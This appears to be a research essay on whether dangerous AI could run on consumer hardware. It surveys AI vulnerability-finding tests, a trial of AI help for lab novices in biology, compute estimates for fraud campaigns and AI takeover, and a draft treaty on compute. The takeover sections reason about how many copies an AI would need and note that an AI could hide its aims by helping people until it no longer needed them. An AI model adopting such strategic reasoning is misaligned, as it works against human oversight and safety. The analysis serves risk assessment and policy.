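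Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms become possible mostly once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. Other harms keep growing as ability increases, such as the number of computers someone can attack, or depend on an opponent who is also improving. The researchers expect a mixture of these patterns.

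*Meek Models* and the paper by Pilz and colleagues therefore disagree less than they seem. Both predict that people with small budgets will get access to any fixed level of AI ability, so if the danger threshold is absolute, protection would not last under either prediction. They differ over whether the largest developers will keep a useful lead beyond that level. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when this lead lasts a "governance window", in which rules can target a few organisations. They warn that those organisations could also use that period to gather power.

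### What small models can find in software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. This plan makes sense only if the danger threshold is relative and Mythos was well ahead of what attackers had.

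AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, disputed the size of the lead within two days. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he tested eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, on one of Mythos's best-known finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. He showed them the function containing the flaw, and all eight recognised it. The flaw is a common type, in which a program copies more data into a space than the space can hold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the eight, runs on a gaming card, as do Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B after quantization.

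The models did much worse on a subtler flaw that had been in another operating system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. Only gpt-oss-120b, which is too large for a gaming graphics card, explained it fully, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as sound.

A reader then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort followed up by testing each model three times on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised the repair every time, and gpt-oss-20b was wrong in all three runs. This greatly weakens the original result, because a model that reports a flaw in all code would also have scored eight out of eight.

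The more common objection was that Fort had told the models where to look, whereas a real search starts with thousands of files. For the OpenBSD flaw, his instructions even mentioned the behaviour that causes it. Fort had listed these limits himself, and argued that a well-designed program could narrow the search before it used a model.

Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning software, ran a harder version of the test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models had to search the entire file containing each flaw, and each model searched each file eight times. Three were leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open. The models named the flawed function as their main finding in only one of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file and two of the 40 on the FreeBSD file. No model explained either flaw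 completely in any run.

When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs and Qwen in seven. Gemini still missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. Models of every size found it much harder to search for a flaw than to recognise one, and even the leading public models of the time weren't close to Mythos at searching.

Fort's answer, described in *System Over Model*, was a program that shows every file to a cheap model instead of choosing where to look. The model writes a briefing on what the file does, looks for flaws, and then checks its findings several times. With this help, gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in two out of three runs, starting from the whole file, and made no false report about the repaired code. If the runs are independent and each has a two-thirds chance of finding the flaw, at least one of three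 would find it 96% of the time (1 − (1/3)^3). But Fort had written the instructions to suit this family of flaws, and he reports that every model missed some of the flaws AISLE had found in other software.

Fort also ran the program on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 nano. The run took ten hours and produced hundreds of suspected flaws. He checked the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real flaws that nobody had reported, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. All his experiments together cost less than $100.

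An RTX 5090, a gaming card, could do a scan of this size in about five days if gpt-oss wrote 3,000 tokens about each file at 256 tokens a second, or sooner if the card processed several files at once. Someone would still have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's program on about 50 files with two models small enough to run on a local machine. Both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result.

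Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Fort asked his models to reason about how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and none of them came up with the most inventive step in Mythos's method, though he didn't give them tools or let them try anything out.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on whole attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag in 2025 was six to ten months. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly half the cost. The networks had no active defenders, and the open models' safeguards barely slowed the tests.

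AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about two to three times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model released in July, better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models. The argument in Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that these cyber abilities can no longer be limited to trustworthy users was therefore premature in mid-2026.

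GLM-5.2 is far too large for a gaming card, so these lags apply to people with much more hardware. The best model that fits on one card lags by about a year on general tests, and the lag may be longer for attacks with many steps.

### Whether defenders use the time

A lead protects software only if people install the repairs. In the simplest case,

time exposed = time to install the repair − attackers' lag.

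If attackers are four to seven months behind, a company that repairs its systems within a month is never exposed, while one that takes two years is exposed for 17 to 20 months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, reports that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. The formula also understates exposure, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they may then be able to exploit it with a much weaker model.

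According to figures from late 2026, defenders are working very hard and falling behind in places. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as before, so the number exploited roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400.

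Large companies can repair flaws at this pace. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller projects struggle. When VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models, 217 were marked as fixed, and maintainers had yet to fix another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total by then.

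In October, defenders had to react quickly to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unpatched, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

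Defenders found the PHP flaws first and seem to have closed most of the gap in time, which is how a relative threshold should work. But this took an unusually fast response to a widely publicised flaw, and website owners can install a repair in minutes.

Some software has no such owner. IAPS warns that makers of open-source software often lack money and staff, and that they and the firms whose software runs power stations and factories may not have access to the strongest models. If nobody will update a factory's controllers for ten years, the quality of the defenders' AI makes no difference. The threshold for that factory is in effect absolute, and a model that can exploit today's known flaws will still be dangerous to the factory when such a model can run on a phone.

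### Why a stronger defender may not stop a pathogen

A software repair can be copied almost for free, but a vaccine has to be given to people one at a time. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved at most two days.

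An outbreak grows while defenders prepare. In 2021, the G7 set a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. If cases double every four days and nothing slows the spread, one case becomes 34 million in that time. An attacker also chooses when to release the pathogen, and defenders may not notice for weeks.

Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a very capable protein-prediction model may be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. They think defence is particularly uncertain once the attacker's and defender's models are both near a performance ceiling, because the defender then has no better model to rely on and the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack.

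This makes the threshold for pathogens absolute, in the sense that having better AI than the attacker may not protect defenders. Defenders can still raise the threshold with clean indoor air, stockpiles of masks and checks on who can buy dangerous materials, which all make an attack harder even if the attacker has the better model.

The number of people above the threshold also matters. Suppose one capable person in ten million would attempt an attack in any given year. If AI raised the number of capable people from 100,000 to 100 million, attempts would rise from one a century to ten a year. This is why most research has focused on whether AI can help novices.

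### What novices managed in a laboratory

By early 2025, language models outscored most specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the tests couldn't show whether a beginner could do the lab work with such a model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. The tasks used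 a harmless virus, and participants received training only in safety rules and how to use a chatbot.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasts come from a companion survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

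So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly lowered a novice's chance of success, but it probably didn't triple it.

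AI helped most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also got further on average, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

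One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work or watching someone else. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which materials to use. They report that models from 2026 advise more accurately. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with current models could turn out quite differently.

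The trial also gives a rough idea of how much a model running on a gaming card can help a novice at the end of 2026. Its participants could use o3, and by February 2026 a model small enough for such a card had nearly matched o3 on general tests. The small model probably knows fewer specialised facts, but its owner can remove its safeguards, and no company sees what they ask. If the lag stays at about a year, the better advice of 2026 will be available on such a card around the end of 2027.

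Scores on general tests may not predict skill in biology. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate how capable a malicious user could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the resulting model did worse than o3 and at most slightly better than other open-weight models. The study used written tests, and the models it covered are now more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used only an open-weight model.

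### Skill and materials

The novices in the trial had advantages that an attacker would lack. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory that stocked the materials they needed, though they had to work out which to ask for. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Even so, only nine of 153 completed the central tasks. Lack of skill and lack of materials were still serious obstacles for untrained people in 2025, and a better chatbot makes up for only part of the lack of skill.

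Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think biosecurity experts rely too much on this barrier. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their colleagues, and argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology take only basic skills. One result of the trial supports them. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, though this was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Few novices completed the full sequence, which points the other way, but they had only eight weeks of half-days, and a determined person could take years.

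Five of the nine people who finished had no AI. If one novice in fifteen can learn the central steps from videos and web pages, the threshold may depend less on AI than the debate suggests, and more on whether people can get the materials. The trial included only novices. Trained biologists already have the practical skill those novices lacked, and might get more from a model that fills gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues warn that their result doesn't cover models connected to equipment that automates laboratory work. Such equipment could replace some of that skill.

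Limits on computing hardware would therefore raise only one of several obstacles to making an engineered pathogen, and that obstacle may already be low. An AI model running on a gaming card can give advice, but its user would still need a laboratory. Better algorithms won't change that, although they may help someone find a way around controls on materials.

### Whether powerful actors would protect everyone

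Even where a lead in AI could protect people, whoever holds it has to use it for that, and Steven Byrnes doubts that powerful actors would. A company or government with much better AI than anyone else may be too cautious to let it act, may lack the legal authority to take necessary steps such as changing software on other people's computers, or may have other priorities. An AI on a gaming PC could then be dangerous despite the stronger AIs in data centres.

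Project Glasswing is a partial test of Byrnes's argument, and Anthropic did better than the argument would suggest. It held back a product it could have sold, offered up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. The researchers who found the PHP flaws also reported them to the developers rather than exploiting them. But for most of the flaws it found, Anthropic could do no more than report them, and thousands were still unrepaired in November. It had no authority to install repairs itself, which is the kind of limit Byrnes has in mind.

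Software is also the easiest case for defenders because protecting it is profitable. Firms buy security, and an AI company gains customers and goodwill by finding flaws. By contrast, a government that stockpiles masks or cleans the air in public buildings spends money now for a benefit that may never be visible, and its political rivals can call the spending wasteful. The actors with the most compute have no particular reason to fund these measures, and most of the work isn't computing. Byrnes's doubt therefore applies more strongly to pathogens than to software.

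His argument is weaker against a threat that builds up slowly. The PHP developers acted within days because they could see the danger, and governments usually respond once people start to die. An attack that did most of its damage before anyone noticed would give the leaders no chance to respond in time, however much compute they had.

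## One copy or a million: how much hardware a takeover or a campaign needs

An engineered pathogen spreads by itself, so one capable person or AI might be enough to start a pandemic. Taking over a country takes far more work, and an AI that tried it would probably have to run many copies of itself at once. Even if a dangerous model fits on one gaming graphics card, running a million copies would still take a lot of hardware.

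The amount of hardware needed depends on the route to catastrophe. One route is a single act, in which one agent causes harm disproportionate to its effort. Another is a campaign of many similar tasks, such as writing fraudulent emails, which grows with the number of copies at work. An AI that replaced the human economy would have to do all the work it depends on, from mining to making chips.

### What one card can get done

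Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives two ways to convert a model's output into human work. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

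A gaming card running Qwen3.8 27B at 105 tokens a second produces 9 million tokens a day. That equals the output of 38 people measured by human thinking speed, or between 1 and 11 people measured by GPT-5's token use. The card could do a year of one expert's work in a week by the first measure, or in at most seven months by the second. Both estimates assume that the model can do the work at all, and a small model may need more tokens than GPT-5 did.

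For a single act, then, the amount of compute hardly matters once the model is good enough. In a controlled test that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, for example, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Copying a finished attack costs almost nothing, so its author's compute doesn't limit the damage it could do.

### Speed, numbers and quality

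In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways an AI could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

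Speed and number of copies can partly substitute for each other. If 50,000 copies think 15 times as fast as people and work five times as many hours, they do the work of 3.75 million people. But a team can't split up a proof in which each step depends on the last, and faster thinking doesn't make cells grow sooner. Extra hardware also increases the number of copies more easily than their speed. A second card can run a second copy, while splitting one copy across several cards speeds it up only to a point, because the cards have to wait for each other.

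Quality is much harder to replace. For many important tasks, no number of average people can do the work of one expert. Extra copies of a model only add attempts, which don't help with a problem the model can never solve. Steven Byrnes's estimate matters so much because he thinks a single gaming card could run a mind as good as von Neumann's. If small models stay well below that level, running many of them may not make up the difference.

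### Campaigns on ordinary hardware

Campaigns of many small tasks need surprisingly little compute. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how much compute four kinds of abuse would need. He first measured how fast small models are improving. He collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests and tracked the size of the smaller models that reached a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on his list averaged only 52%, and he accepts that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

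He then modelled the four campaigns on real cases:

| Campaign | Scale assumed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Emails impersonating colleagues, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 15 to 30 days |
| Posts by automated accounts, as around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images for blackmail | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
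| Telephone fraud in a cloned voice | One live conversation | 1 to 2 seconds per reply |

Puri measured how many operations and how much memory traffic each post, image or spoken reply took on a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. He sampled many combinations of message length, model size and timing, with language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. He widened each campaign's range by a factor of ten at both ends to allow for background research and more efficient software. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle a large part of every range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the upper end for every campaign.

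The automated accounts in the Brexit case posted about 65,000 messages. At 75 tokens each, that is about 4.9 million tokens, which a gaming card could generate in 13 hours.

Puri's simulations measure the cost of producing the material, not whether it would work. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns. In the email case, he assumes that the attackers already control the accounts they write from. He says the Brexit posts are thought to have influenced the vote, but doesn't estimate how many votes they changed. None of the four cases is a catastrophe of the size at issue here. The Ubiquiti fraud, for example, cost about a twentieth of the $1 billion in California's definition.

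Limits on compute might keep such campaigns small, but Puri argues that impact doesn't always grow with scale. He gives the example of a pathogen, with which very little compute could do enormous harm. He agrees that scale makes some threats worse, such as mass surveillance and drone swarms. A government that wanted a model to listen to every citizen would need compute in proportion to the population.

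Puri also argues that lower compute limits would restrict ordinary users first. By his estimate, predicting the shapes of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP. The 65,000 posts would take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP on a model with 7 billion parameters, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop the protein predictions. But he overstates this in saying that all five ordinary workloads he examined need more compute than any of the campaigns. He puts a day of call-centre transcription at no more than 10^14 FLOP, far less than the posts would take.

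### The hardware for a million copies

The hardware and power needed to run many human-level minds depend on how much each one uses. Byrnes estimates one RTX 4090 per mind, which draws 450 watts, while Jacob Cannell has suggested ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts.

| Copies | At one 450-watt card each | At ten cards and 10 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 watts | 10 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 450 kilowatts | 10 megawatts |
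| 100,000 | 45 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| 1 million | 450 megawatts | 10 gigawatts |
| 10 million | 4.5 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |
| 10 billion | 4.5 terawatts | 100 terawatts |

By Byrnes's estimate, a million copies would use less than half the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. By Cannell's estimate, they would need 10 million cards and about as much power as all the world's AI chips drew at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts that total at just over 10 gigawatts. Cannell assumes one kilowatt per card, which is realistic once cooling and networking are included. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents running on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each.

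Today's language models need much less hardware per copy, because identical copies can share one set of parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second from a model with a trillion parameters, if each request has 8,000 tokens of input. At that rate, a million copies writing 35 tokens a second each would need about 6,000 chips. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of agents on long tasks, each copy needs a far larger cache and the total rises to about 240,000 chips.

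Byrnes expects a dangerous AI to keep learning while it works. Its copies would gradually diverge, so they could share fewer parameters, and each might need its own card.

### Cannell's ten billion minds

In an online discussion, Cannell argued that a sudden takeover would need far more than a million copies. He supposed that a superintelligence able to defeat humanity needs the brainpower of 10 billion people. At ten GPUs per person, that means 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, nearly thirty times the electricity the world generates. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced nanotechnology to make computing about a million times more efficient, and Cannell accepts that this would reduce the requirement to 100 megawatts and the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs. But he considers such nanotechnology mostly unrealistic.

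Several readers thought 10 billion was far too many. One thought it was too high by at least five orders of magnitude. He thought simulating 10 million people would probably be enough, and that an AI could manage with far fewer by avoiding the waste in how people coordinate. Another pointed out that at any given moment most people are stacking shelves, driving or relaxing, and aren't working on the problems that matter for building better computers.

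By Cannell's figures, ten million minds would need 100 gigawatts, ten times what all AI chips used at the start of 2026. But if he is off by five orders of magnitude, 100,000 minds would be enough, and a single site the size of New Carlisle could run them.

Readers also asked why intelligence should add up in proportion to hardware when human groups get much less efficient as they grow. Cannell answered that he hadn't assumed it did. He used one human brain as a unit and marked two points on a curve that could have any shape between them. He did assume that the superintelligence would face a civilisation with plenty of computers and AI of its own.

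His most important reply was that the 10 billion is a rough guess at the intellectual work needed to invent a much better kind of computing hardware, comparable to all the work that went into today's chip factories. He said taking over the world would probably require less. The figure is therefore an argument against the idea that an AI could outthink all of humanity within days, but it isn't a minimum for a takeover. Coups have succeeded with a few thousand soldiers, because the plotters took control of an existing state and most people went on obeying it.

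Cannell makes a second argument from hardware in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. To become much smarter, an AI has to train an improved version of itself, and he assumes that each step up takes about ten times as much compute as the last. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If a human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the next step takes 10^27, which would occupy all those GPUs for more than a week.

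That count is long out of date. The 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a day at full speed. They would need less than a day for the step that Cannell thought would take more than a week, and about eight more days for the step after it. His method still gives a useful limit, but that limit changes every year. He adds that growth in computing makes the rest of civilisation more capable, and so harder to overpower.

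### How many minds the world's chips could run

According to Epoch AI, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce between 500 million (for long inputs) and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Even 500 million tokens a second is 43 trillion a day. At the rate GPT-5 uses tokens, that equals the work of 5 to 54 million people, compared with about 3.5 billion workers worldwide.

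If this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, it would match the human workforce in number three to five years later. Capacity for agents has recently grown even faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that 4.6-fold rise with 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic speed alone. Growth this fast can't last very long, because yearly spending on AI hardware was already approaching $1 trillion when Epoch AI published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

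These workers can do only tasks that AI can already do, and other ways of counting them give very different numbers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same compute by 10^15 FLOP/s, a common figure for the brain, gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because GPT-5 writing at the speed of human thought uses at most about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If minds that can do everything people do need as much compute as a brain, the estimates based on tokens are far too high. Epoch AI has since put an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

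### An AI that can do without people

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run the power stations, mines and chip factories it depends on. Byrnes points out that it would have to do their work with robots, controlled by whatever chips were left. Its survival would therefore depend on how many chips each mind required. If each mind required a large cluster, the AI would need people until many more chips had been built.

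The 15 million H100-equivalents of early 2026 could perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Counting speed alone, they could run:

| Compute per mind | Source of the estimate | Minds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | Byrnes's upper bound | 150 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Carlsmith's middling figure for the brain | 15 million |
| Ten GPUs | Cannell | 1.5 million |
| 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | Metaculus forecasters, median | 50,000 |

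An AI with 150 million minds would have about as many workers as the United States, while one with 50,000 would have only as many as a small town, too few to keep a chip industry going. Chips also wear out, and if they last five years on average, the AI would have to make about 3 million H100-equivalents a year to keep its numbers constant.

An economy without people could be far smaller than ours, because nobody would need food, housing, schools or hospitals. Many robots could run on programs much simpler than a human-level mind. But the AI would still need enough robots, and extra computing power couldn't make up for a shortage of them. Geography would matter as well. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI, while the factories that make the most advanced chips are mostly in Taiwan.

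The need for human labour would restrain an AI only if it wanted to keep running, and only until it had enough chips and robots. An AI that planned ahead could leave people in place, or even help them build more chips and robots, until it no longer needed people. The need for labour wouldn't restrain a person who used a model to make a pathogen.

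## The MIRI draft treaty and the case for overseeing all computation

If one person with a gaming PC and a laboratory could start a pandemic, watching the data centres wouldn't prevent it. Some people conclude that governments would need universal computation oversight, meaning rules or monitoring that cover every capable computer and not just large clusters. The argument goes like this:

1. The compute needed for an AI that can cause a catastrophe keeps falling.
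2. It will fall far enough for machines that millions of people own.
3. Among so many owners, someone will cause a catastrophe with such an AI or lose control of it.
4. Defenders won't be able to absorb the harm.
5. Governments must therefore oversee every capable machine.

There is strong evidence that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls over time, but nobody knows whether it will fall far enough for home computers to run dangerous AI. Defence looks weakest against engineered pathogens and stronger against software flaws. Even if the first four claims are true, the case for overseeing all computation holds only if oversight would stop most of the catastrophes and do less harm than it prevents.

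### Mad science and easy nukes

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in his half-joking Moore's Law of Mad Science, named after the forecast that chips would keep gaining transistors at a steady rate. According to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the rule is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

Nobody has measured such a minimum, but the rule illustrates how quickly the number of capable people could grow. On the usual scale, about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people have an IQ above 160, and about 11 million have one above 145. If the minimum started at 160, it would fall to 145 after 22.5 years, and over 40 times as many people would then be able to destroy the world. Computers have a similar distribution, with a few giant clusters at the top and millions of gaming PCs and billions of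 phones below them.

Nick Bostrom developed the idea much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

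In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

To show what a black ball might look like, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but it couldn't fully explain why without spreading the secret, and some of the students it expelled would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass, but scattered pieces would remain. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the authorities rely on informants, police raids and continuous digital monitoring. If dangerous AI came to need little enough compute, governments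 would have the same trouble confiscating computers as they would confiscating glass.

Bostrom thinks a general ability to deal with inventions that would let anyone cause mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance, in some cases already in place before the invention exists. He calls this preventive policing. In his most extreme illustration, "freedom officers" monitor everyone through a wearable "freedom tag". One participant in a forum discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* wanted him to reconsider that passage before publication, though they took it as a hypothetical and not a recommendation.

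Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in a narrow case, where biotechnology is so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. The commenter also quotes him as saying that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

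### A one-in-a-billion chance

A simple calculation shows why large numbers of owners worry people. Suppose 100 million people own a machine that can run a dangerous AI, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^100,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 10%.

Over ten years it is 1 − e^−1, or about 63%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

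| Owners | Yearly chance per owner | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 1 in a billion | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| 130,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The last row uses the number of people who had apparently bought an RTX 4090 when Steven Byrnes made his estimate. The risk is far smaller if a dangerous AI can run only on the newest top graphics card than if it can run on any decent PC.

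The chance per owner matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. An annual chance of one in a billion would be right if one owner in ten million tried to cause a catastrophe each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeded. The figure could be much lower for a pathogen, because success would depend heavily on skill and materials. It could be much higher if the AI might escape its owner's control, because the owner's intentions would then matter less.

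The chances may not be independent either, because millions of owners might run copies of the same model. Suppose there is a 10% probability that catastrophe is fairly easy to cause, giving each owner a yearly chance of one in 100 million, and a 90% probability that it is impossible. Each owner's average yearly chance is still one in a billion, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is now only about 10%, because there is a 90% probability that no owner can cause one.

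The same calculation shows how reliable oversight would have to be. If oversight prevented 90% of the catastrophes, the ten-year risk in the original example would fall from 63% to about 10%. Reducing the risk to 1% would require preventing 99% of them. Monitoring 99% of computers might not achieve that, because people planning harm have the most reason to use the unmonitored 1%.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

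Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has drafted a treaty that would control computing hardware on a large scale without going as far as universal oversight. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published its text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building a superintelligence, which the treaty defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The main limits are these:

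| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted training | Over 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips together | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

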